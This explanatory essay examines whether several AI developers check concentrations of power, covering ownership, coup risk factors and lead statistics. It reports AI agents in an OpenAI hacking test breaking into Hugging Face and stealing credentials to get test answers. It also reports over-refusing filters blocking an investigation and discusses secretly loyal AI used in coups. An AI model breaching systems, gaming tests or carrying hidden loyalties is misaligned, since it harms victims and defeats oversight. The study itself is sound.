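# Whether Many Developers, Private and State-Run, Guard Against Concentration of Power over AI

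## What concentration of power over AI means, and who the developers are

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models come from a few frontier developers, organizations that train models at or near the highest existing level of capability. Most are companies in the United States and China. There are few of them partly because entry is so expensive. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has computing commitments of nearly $900 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Governments regulate these companies and buy from them, and some people in politics and the industry now talk of public shareholdings. The worry is that a few people, in a company or a government, might gain power that nobody else can check.

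One proposed safeguard is to keep several developers in operation, some private and some state-run. How many developers there should be is a separate question from who should own or direct them. People often conflate the two, as when they answer a call for a single national project by defending private enterprise, which addresses ownership rather than the number of developers.

### Concentration of power

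Power is concentrated when one person or a small group can impose decisions on everyone else and no other body can stop or remove them. A government with a large majority imposes decisions on a whole country, but its power is not concentrated in this sense if courts can strike those decisions down and voters can dismiss the government.

Neither a large market share nor great wealth amounts to concentrated power over AI. A company that sold most of the world's AI services could set prices and choose its customers, but a competition authority could still break it up and a legislature could still regulate it. Anthropic's seven co-founders held stakes worth nearly $150 billion at the price of the company's first share sale, according to a Reuters calculation reported by The Korea Times. That much money buys influence, but it gives them no authority over a court or an army.

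An AI system that escapes human control is a separate danger, because then no human group holds the power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause. It uses "misalignment" for systems that pursue goals in conflict with what people intended, and places power concentration among systemic risks, which grow out of the way AI spreads through society and do not require any system to misbehave. A deliberate seizure of power using AI would fit better under its heading of misuse. The definition above covers both gradual concentration and deliberate seizure.

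The distinction between concentration of power and misalignment is less clear when an AI system has a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition, built into the system, to serve one person or group. Such a system would deceive nearly everyone who used it while doing exactly what its builder wanted, so it could concentrate power without the builder losing control of it.

Power could concentrate without any such trick. A developer might gain a decisive lead, an advantage in capability so large that its rivals together could not resist it. Or a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems while everyone else works with weaker ones.

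### Number and ownership

Pluralism means that several developers are comparably capable and can act independently of one another. Five companies under one owner would not qualify, nor would one developer well ahead of nine others. People hope pluralism will provide countervailing power, which is power held by one organization that limits what another can do. Centralization, by contrast, merges a country's or an alliance's most advanced AI development into one project, whoever owns it.

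Who owns AI developers is a separate question from how many there are. A state-run developer is one that a government owns or directs, not a private company that the government regulates or buys from. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), shows how the number can change while ownership stays the same. Bostrom proposes that shareholder-owned companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that can do most of what people can do. Their investors would come from all over the world and include foreign governments, up to a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. He describes two versions of the proposal without favoring either. In the first, governments help a single company gain a big lead by subsidizing it, restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips and waiving antitrust enforcement while it buys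 those competitors up. In the second, there are several companies, and governments give none of that help.

Combining number with ownership gives four main cases.

| Case | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One state project | An American "Manhattan Project for AI", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb | Proposed |
| One private monopoly | The single company in Bostrom's model | Proposed |
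| Several private firms | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX in the United States | Existing |
| Several developers of both kinds | A public AI body beside private firms, modelled on the Tennessee Valley Authority | Proposed |

People most often associate the single state project with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who discussed it in a 2024 essay. The mixed case draws on *Why we need a TVA for AI* by Kim, a professor of business administration. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is an American public body that expanded public control over hydroelectric power after Congress rejected Henry Ford's bid for a government dam and factories. Kim reports that advocates want a larger government role in computing capacity, electricity and data infrastructure, and in AI models for nuclear fusion, codebreaking and national defence.

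The number of developers also depends on whether one counts worldwide or within a single country. Bostrom describes the Manhattan Project idea as a contest between an American project and a similar one in China. There would then be two developers in the world but only one in each country, so an American citizen would face a fully centralized project at home.

### Degrees of state involvement

Regulation is the lightest degree of state control. The state sets rules for a whole industry and lets each company decide what to build within them. Kalash's *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026) gives the example of the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which treats AI software as a product and imposes liability for harm regardless of fault. In the United States, the Trump administration has also used a voluntary accord signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, OpenAI,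 Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia. At a meeting on 3 December 2026, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January 2027.

Purchasing gives a government the leverage of a large customer. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) lists governments among those building on the company's platform. A government can stop buying, and a company can refuse the government's terms. Anthropic and the US Department of War fell into dispute over a relationship of this kind. Subsidies give a government similar leverage. Kalash describes the IndiaAI Mission's support for domestic developers through public money and access to computing capacity.

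Through shareholding, the state acquires part of the company itself. The US government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during the second Trump administration, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The best known is a roughly 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which President Trump announced in August 2025, days after calling for its chief executive to resign. Earlier administrations took such stakes mostly in wars or financial crises and with lawmakers' approval, but this one has acted without Congress. Government stakes in AI developers have so far only been discussed. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a 5% public stake in each of the leading companies. Kalash mentions reports that India's government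 could take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI.

Under command, the state makes decisions while the owners keep their shares. A golden share is a limited form of command. It carries a veto over certain decisions, however small a stake it represents. The US government obtained one in US Steel in 2025. An order to train, withhold or hand over a model would be a much stronger form.

Ownership is the last degree of state control, and the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Nationalization means transferring a private company, or effective command over it, to the state, so it can happen without the state buying any shares. It doesn't necessarily reduce the number of developers, since a government could take over four companies and either keep them separate or merge them.

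Public control is the wider term, covering any arrangement that lets a government make decisions about AI development, from voting shares to full ownership. It excludes regulation, purchasing and non-voting shares. Kalash defines nationalization much more broadly, counting subsidies, dependence on government contracts and export controls as early forms of it, and concludes that the nationalization of AI "has already begun". That is a defensible description of the trend, but it uses the same word for a chip subsidy and the seizure of a company.

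### The developers and their owners in December 2026

The newest American models date from November 2026. In his AI newsletter of 19 November, Zvi Mowshowitz lists Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol from OpenAI, and Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen from Google. Their scores are close on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where Fable has 65, Astra 62 and Neon 61, though these scores don't show how long a lead lasts. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max ranks below Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the start-up Moonshot AI. Mowshowitz notes a very large gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

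Anthropic's ownership changed most in these months. It listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, passing the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and SpaceX also train models inside larger listed businesses, so Anthropic is the first publicly traded frontier AI company, as press reports called it, only if those three are excluded. The $2 trillion valuation in the headlines is based on the opening price of $111.50. The shares closed at just over $97, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), which implies a valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion.

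Money and votes lie in different hands at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the US securities regulator before the sale, describes the arrangement:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board.
- A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on other general matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. That share carries no right to profits.
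- Ordinary public shares have one vote each.
- Business partners mostly hold shares without votes, which generally turn into ordinary shares on sale to an unaffiliated buyer.

Employees have another class of shares that votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust would run the company only once enough founders had left.

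The largest of the partners without votes are also competitors. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Both rent computing capacity to Anthropic and resell its models while selling models of their own. Amazon also owns notes that would lift its stake to 23.6% if it could convert them all, which a cap currently prevents. (These percentages do not compare directly with the "about 10%" that press reports give for the founders. Amazon's 14.6% was worth about $161 billion at the offer price and the founders' tenth nearly $150 billion, so the two figures must use different share counts.)

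OpenAI remains unlisted, though it is reportedly aiming to list in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. According to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026), the foundation owns 26% and Microsoft 27%, but only the foundation appoints the board. Those percentages match the company's October 2025 restructuring and are probably too high now, because OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia. The deal valued the company at $730 billion before the new money. At that valuation, the new investors would receive about 13% of the company, and the foundation's and Microsoft's stakes would each shrink to around 23%. Amazon held roughly 5% by the end of July, according to a Financial Times report cited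 in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia therefore each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Siegler, who had tallied such stakes in March, pointed out in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026) that none was controlling.

| Developer | Country | Ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | United States | Listed since November 2026; votes split between the founders' company and the trust |
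| OpenAI (GPT) | United States | Unlisted; under the control of a nonprofit foundation |
| Google (Gemini) | United States | Part of Alphabet, a listed company |
| Meta | United States | Listed company |
| SpaceX (Grok) | United States | Listed since June 2026 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | Listed company |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | China | Start-up with venture investors, Alibaba among them |
| DeepSeek | China | Grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer |
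| Zhipu AI (GLM) | China | Grew out of Tsinghua University; took money from city governments' funds in 2025 |

None of the Chinese developers in the table began as a government project, although shareholdings alone do not show how far Beijing can direct them. According to Kalash, China is pursuing AI infrastructure as an industrial and geopolitical undertaking, and the Gulf states are building AI with money from their sovereign wealth funds.

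No government is publicly known to run a frontier AI project. Bostrom wrote the same in 2025 about national governments and international organizations, and the government stakes in companies disclosed since then do not amount to such a project. The American holdings that CBS News describes are in chips, steel, magnets and minerals. In December 2026, President Trump was reportedly considering a stake in Nvidia, whose main business is the chips that other companies use to train their models. A classified project would not appear in these records.

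## The argument that several developers check one another

People who want to keep several AI developers argue that the developers watch one another. If the head of one company tried to use its AI to take control of a country, rivals with similar technology could notice, raise the alarm and help stop the attempt, whereas a single developer would have no such rivals.

The argument has four premises:

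1. **Comparable capability.** The rivals' systems are good enough to detect and resist what the offender does.
2. **Independence.** No shared owner, supplier or government can silence or command all the rivals together.
3. **Motive.** The rivals stand to lose from the abuse, or to gain by exposing it.
4. **Means.** The rivals can see enough to recognize an abuse, and they have some way to act on it, such as evidence to publish, a court to go to or systems to defend with.

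Pluralism as defined earlier covers only capability and independence. A country could therefore have full pluralism and get no protection from it, if rivals had no reason to expose an abuse or no evidence of one. Exposing an abuse also takes less capability than resisting one. A single well-informed rival with a mediocre model can expose an abuse by publishing a leaked document, but fending off a cyberattack by the world's best AI system would take rivals with strong systems of their own.

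### Madison and Galbraith

James Madison made the classic version of this argument about governments in *Federalist* No. 51, a 1788 essay in favour of ratifying the US Constitution. He considered elections the main control on a government but wanted further precautions. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, and his chief precaution was to give officials in each branch the constitutional means and personal motives to resist the other branches.

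To keep the branches independent, Madison also wanted the members of each to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and to depend on them as little as possible for their pay. He conceded that the branches could not be equally strong, since the legislature predominates in a republic, so he favoured splitting it into two houses.

The analogy with AI developers is loose, because Madison's branches of government hold legal powers over one another. A president can veto a bill and Congress can impeach a president, but Anthropic has no such power over OpenAI. A developer that discovers an abuse by a rival has to take it to the press, a court or the government. That works much less well if the abuser is the head of the government.

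The economist John Kenneth Galbraith introduced the term "countervailing power" in his 1952 book *American Capitalism*. A few big firms dominated many American industries, and Galbraith doubted that competition restrained them much. He thought the restraint came from the other side of the market, from retail chains big enough to force down manufacturers' prices and unions strong enough to bargain with employers. The economist George Stigler objected that two powerful parties bargaining with each other might share the gains at the public's expense.

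Galbraith's account implies that a frontier developer's large customers and its suppliers of chips and computing capacity would be best placed to restrain it. The idea that rivals restrain each other owes more to Madison.

### What a single project would remove

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson set out the case against merging AI developers. The paper, which they describe as a rough research note, comes from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Hadshar and Davidson compare a West with several AGI projects to a West with one, and identify three ways a merger would concentrate power.

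Centralizing AI development in a single project would concentrate power most directly by removing rivals. The project would hold resources that several developers had shared, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to spot malpractice and an incentive to expose it. The project would also lose a commercial incentive to show that its systems serve the public rather than their maker, though that incentive is weak if customers can't tell the difference.

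A single project would also give outsiders less access to advanced AI, because a monopoly lacks the competition that forces companies to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. Hadshar and Davidson have in mind future systems that would let people shape their lives in ways nobody can today, so anyone without access would lose a great deal of power relative to the project.

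The remaining route is closer integration with the US government. Hadshar and Davidson expect the government to work closely with AGI developers however many there are. But its attention is limited (there is only one president), so a single project would get more of it than any one of several. The project would also gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. This seems the weakest of their three points, since a government can deal with a whole industry at once. The American AI accord, for example, already covers five frontier developers and Nvidia.

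How much a merger would add to the concentration of power depends on how concentrated the industry would become without one and on how the single project is designed. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Rules could require it to disclose its capabilities and risk analyses, or bar it from buying advertising, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians.

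Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would protect people less reliably than competition does, because a project would follow them as a matter of policy, not to survive commercially. They ask what would make a project obey its rules once it had enormous power, and say they have seen no plan that comes close to answering this.

A company that withholds good models from its customers loses those customers to rivals without any official having to act, whereas a rule works only while somebody is willing to enforce it. But competition also depends on policy, because antitrust law discourages the companies from merging and a government could end the competition by nationalizing them.

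Hadshar and Davidson consider another objection, that the leading project might gain a decisive lead once AI takes over AI research, and that power would then centralize whatever anyone had planned. They reply that governments could prevent this through outside oversight and by requiring the leader to share some of its technology. But the rivals would then depend on rules to survive, and those rules could be withdrawn just like the ones inside a single project.

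They also reject the view that rising costs make a single project inevitable. Higher training costs tend to reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could split the revenue and both cover their costs. A government that wants close involvement for national security reasons can use defence contracts and partnerships without merging developers.

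They find it very unclear whether centralization would be good or bad, but guess that it is probably bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They think it could reduce racing between Western companies and better protect models from theft, but they expect these benefits to be modest. They accept that they could be wrong about this, or that somebody might design a single project with robust safeguards.

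The choice between one project and several depends heavily on how someone weighs other dangers. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. A reader who put it at 50%, and thought a merger would cut it substantially, could accept everything they say about power and still prefer one project. They also believe that the gap between good and bad versions of either arrangement is much larger than the gap between the two arrangements.

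### Three risk factors for a coup

Davidson and Hadshar returned to the subject with Lukas Finnveden in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider how one person or a small group could seize a country by using AI that surpasses the top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They judge the risk to be significantly higher with a single frontier project, but still serious with several similarly capable companies. This is partly because additional developers would reduce some of the three risk factors they identify much more than others.

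**Singular loyalty** means an AI workforce openly obeys one leader. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. A leader who could replace them with obedient machines would escape that limit. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army threatened by a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and nobody settles what they should do when his orders conflict with the law.

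More developers would do little to prevent this, because the customer decides whom the robots obey. Five suppliers working to the same specification would all deliver robots that obey the customer. A company could refuse the contract, but having more suppliers makes it easier for the government to find a willing one. Protection has to come from whoever can constrain the government, such as a legislature or a court.

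Rivals could help most against **secret loyalty**. In the main scenario, AI systems have taken over the research at a company, and its chief executive orders them to make the next generation covertly loyal to him. Each generation passes this loyalty to the next, until an army deploys one of them. If there were only one project, nobody outside it would know enough about hiding loyalties to find one. The project could audit itself, but the AI systems doing the audit might have the same hidden loyalty. Comparably skilled rivals would know what to look for, and different developers' systems could monitor one another in sensitive places.

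A thorough audit, however, needs access to a model's internal workings and training data, which companies have good reason to keep from competitors. A plot might also need only a minority of the military's AI systems. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggested that 10% could be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The figure was illustrative, but the reasoning comes from research on ordinary coups, which often succeed because the plotters convince everyone else that they have already won.

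If five suppliers each provided a fifth of an army's systems, each would have twice the share that Davidson mentioned. Buying from several suppliers would then protect the government only if the other suppliers' systems actively defended it, because a coup using one supplier's systems would succeed if the others stayed neutral.

**Exclusive access** to advanced AI can arise because one developer is ahead of the others, or because people inside a company can use systems that outsiders can't. Having more developers helps with the first problem, because several organizations then have advanced systems and a commercial reason to sell them, but it does much less about the second. Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI sped up AI research, a few months could mean an enormous difference in capability. Companies will probably never offer the public their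 most dangerous capabilities, such as advanced hacking. Yet a chief executive might demand unrestricted and unmonitored use of them, and employees would find it hard to refuse.

Five developers would therefore mean five small groups with privileged access. Each group would have some protection against the other four, but more people would be in a position to attempt a coup. The protection also depends on which AI systems customers use. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the armed forces can choose among several AI advisers, but most officers rely on the best one. The plotters hack it and use it to tell the whole military that the coup already has broad support.

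The three factors also reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to the best research systems could use them to create secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. Rivals would reduce that danger too by narrowing the gap in capability.

### The chance that an abuse stays hidden

The strength of the argument depends on whether developers act independently. Suppose that a developer abuses its power and that each of four rivals has a 30% chance of exposing it. If the rivals act independently, the chance that none of them exposes the abuse is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. With only one rival, the chance that the abuse stays hidden would be 70%.

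Now suppose that a common pressure, such as a government secrecy order, silences all four rivals half the time. The abuse stays hidden in all of those cases and, as before, in 24% of the others, so it stays hidden 62% of the time overall (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24).

If a common pressure silences all *n* rivals with probability *c*, and otherwise each independently has a chance *p* of exposing an abuse, the abuse stays hidden with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ. This never falls below *c*, however many rivals there are.

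| Number of rivals | No common pressure | Pressure silences all a quarter of the time | Pressure silences all half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 78% | 85% |
| 4 | 24% | 43% | 62% |
| 8 | 6% | 29% | 53% |

With four rivals and pressure that works half the time, the chance that an abuse stays hidden is 62%. Doubling the number of rivals lowers it to 53%, while halving how often the pressure works lowers it to 43%. On these assumptions, a government that wanted abuses to come out would do better to protect the independence of the existing developers than to bring in four more.

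The chance that the abuse stays hidden rises from 24% to 62% for two reasons. The common pressure makes the rivals fall silent together, and it also cuts each rival's overall chance of exposing the abuse from 30% to 15%. Four independent rivals with a 15% chance each would leave the abuse hidden 52% of the time, so with four rivals most of the increase comes from each rival's lower chance of exposing it. With eight rivals, falling silent together matters much more, because the abuse would stay hidden 27% of the time if they were independent with a 15% chance each, and 53% under the common pressure.

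These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. The calculation also leaves out whether the risk of exposure would deter someone from attempting the abuse, and whether exposure would stop it.

A secrecy order is one example of a pressure that several developers could face at once. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar considered the objection that almost everybody, including people at the trailing AI companies, would have every reason to resist a tiny group taking control, because they would lose by it. She replied that events might move too fast for institutions to respond, and that people might not notice what was happening or might mistake it for ordinary corruption. Wars or unemployment could distract them, and large returns on investment could buy off the people with the most influence.

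Speed, confusion and distraction would affect all the rivals at the same time, so the calculation should count them as part of the common pressure. They could also keep a rival from acting even when it has a great deal to lose.

### Exposure in practice

Two recent events offer some evidence on whether AI companies can and will expose one another's problems, though neither involved an attempt to seize power.

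In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and they published the results on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, in which a version of Claude probed four OpenAI models for harmful behaviour in thousands of simulated conversations. The reasoning model o3 did at least as well as Anthropic's own models. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with plainly harmful requests, such as for advice on planning terrorist attacks, and usually did so when simply asked directly.

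OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. They were more vulnerable than o3 and o4-mini to prompts designed to defeat their safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which kept errors down but made them less useful. OpenAI concluded that AI companies must continue to "hold each other accountable".

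Each company was thus able to find faults in a competitor's models and willing to publish them. But the two had agreed to the exercise beforehand, and each relaxed some of its safety filters so the other could run its tests. They also exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. A company hiding an abuse would probably not agree to such terms.

The tests also covered only models already on sale. Bowman and colleagues could not use tests that require access to a model's private reasoning, and they did not have GPT-5, which OpenAI released before the results came out. Someone who wanted to misuse an AI system to gain power would probably use an internal one, which competitors cannot access.

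The other event began without anyone's agreement. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described thousands of automated actions and the theft of several credentials (passwords and access keys). The company did not yet know which model was behind the attack.

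OpenAI later published a technical report on how it traced the attack to its own systems. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. The next day, staff investigating that alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's AI agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability, to steal the test answers.

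People inside OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier. Around 26 May, one team observed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a software server. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the activity that led to the break-in began the next day.

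This supports the claim that outsiders notice things that insiders let pass. Hugging Face announced the break-in within days, while OpenAI had allowed the tests to continue. But Hugging Face was the victim of the attack, not a rival frontier developer, so the case is closer to Galbraith's idea than to Madison's. It noticed because its monitoring software detected signs of the intrusion in its own systems, whereas a secret loyalty might leave no such signs until somebody used it.

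The public learned who was responsible because OpenAI cooperated. Hugging Face might have worked it out from the server name, though there is no way to be sure. OpenAI's alert came from separate activity on its own network, so OpenAI might have found the stolen credentials even without the announcement. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, so its managers had less to hide than a group plotting to seize power would have.

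Other companies pressed OpenAI afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details. A month later, OpenAI published its technical report alongside an independent study of the agents' behaviour by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some matters were still undisclosed.

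The investigation also produced a small example of several developers failing in the same way. Hugging Face first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with frontier models that companies sell over the internet. The companies' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Another developer with the same kind of filter would not have helped. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, which it could run on its own computers without anyone's permission.

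## Whether rival developers stay equal and independent

Rivals can restrain a developer only while they keep up with it and nobody can stop them all at once. Test scores show fairly well how close the leading companies have been. Independence is harder to judge because it depends on supply contracts and shareholdings that are only partly public.

### How often the lead changes hands

The research organization Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at a little over three months.

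The leading model has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*. In eight of those changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. The other nine moved the lead between companies, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's list of record holders.

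| Company in the lead | From | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Still leading in early August |

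Between the release of Claude 3 Opus and June 2026, OpenAI led about 80% of the time. The turnover among models therefore makes the contest between companies look more even than it was.

The size of a lead matters more to the pluralist argument than who holds it, and leads at the top have been small. Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 0.8-point lead equals about three weeks of progress.

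Applying the same conversion to other companies shows a much wider spread. These are the best scores for models released by 2 August 2026.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Approximate months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | Less than 1 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 7 |
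| DeepSeek | V4 Flash | 154.4 | 7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 7 |
| SpaceX | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 7 |

Only two companies were within a month of the frontier. Google, which had led the previous November, was behind two Chinese developers. By this November, its newest model was again close to the leaders on a different index, published by Artificial Analysis, so a seven-month gap need not last.

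The two Chinese developers were also closer than usual. Epoch AI calculated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. No Chinese model had led the index in that time.

All these figures leave out unreleased models. A company whose released models match its rivals' could be well ahead of them internally, and outsiders could not tell from the scores.

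### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models give outsiders a capable system that no developer can switch off. Hugging Face used one to investigate the July break-in when commercial models refused to help. The protection that open-weight models offer depends partly on how far they lag behind the best closed models.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which no closed model had been significantly better. This test is generous, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the statistical resamples Epoch AI used to represent uncertainty in the scores. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months.

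The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. That is consistent with the stricter estimate, so six or seven months seems a better figure than four for how long an open-weight model takes to actually equal an older closed one.

Other tests give a similar range. In June 2026, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

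The true lag is probably longer than these comparisons suggest. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. The leading closed developers also hold back some of their best models. The lag has not been shrinking, since an earlier analysis with the same index found that it averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

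A model six months behind the most advanced one can still help an outsider read through logs or check a suspicious document. It would be much less useful against a cyberattack by the newest system, because a defender may need to find weaknesses before the attacker does.

### The dispute over natural monopoly

Past scores cannot show whether the companies will stay close. Some scholars expect the industry to shrink to one or two firms because they think it is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply at a lower total cost than several could. Railways are the usual example, since a second line between the same towns costs about as much as the first.

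The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that an AI company's average cost per answer falls as it gains users, because training a model costs a great deal once while answering each question costs little. They also argue that a company with a popular model gathers more data about what people want and uses it to improve the model, which attracts more users.

Goldstein and Salib reject both arguments in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (*Minnesota Law Review*, 2026). They accept that only a few firms can afford to train the world's best model. But they think other firms can follow soon afterwards at much lower cost, and that this keeps the leaders from charging monopoly prices for long.

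Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics reply that the $5 million leaves out the cost of the research that made the training so cheap. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out its research costs too, and that anyone can now use DeepSeek's published methods.

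They give two reasons why following the leading developers should stay cheap. First, better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality about every eight months, according to an Epoch AI estimate they cite. Second, performance rises slowly with computing power, so a developer can save a lot of money by accepting a slightly weaker model.

The saving from better methods is smaller over six months than their argument suggests. If the cost of a given quality halves every eight months, a developer that waits six months still pays 59% of what the leader paid. Meanwhile, the cost of training frontier models has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, according to an academic estimate cited in Grogan's *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Together, these trends mean a developer six months behind pays about 38% of the cost of the current best model, and one a year behind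 pays about 15%.

On these trends, matching a $5 billion model would cost $1.9 billion after six months and about $740 million after a year. DeepSeek did far better than the trends predict, so they may be a poor guide to what a talented team can do. But they suggest that staying close to the front will get more expensive, though it will remain cheaper than leading.

High training costs matter less if the market is large enough. Goldstein and Salib compare a training cost of perhaps $1 billion with about $5 billion a year for running the models and more than $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, several firms could each train a model and earn back the cost. The figures are from 2025, and spending and revenue have grown greatly since.

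Goldstein and Salib argue that user feedback has become much less important. Companies now improve their models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that worked. Progress depends on engineers who can design good problems and realistic practice environments. Too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering. They concede that user data could matter again if AI has to learn practical trades by guiding people through real work.

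They have a weaker answer to another kind of feedback. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) describes a cycle in which more computing capacity leads to better models, better models bring in customers, and the revenue pays for more computing capacity. This cycle works without user data. Investors can break it by financing a newcomer, as they did with OpenAI and Anthropic when Google seemed bound to become a monopolist. A newcomer today would need far more money than either company did at the start.

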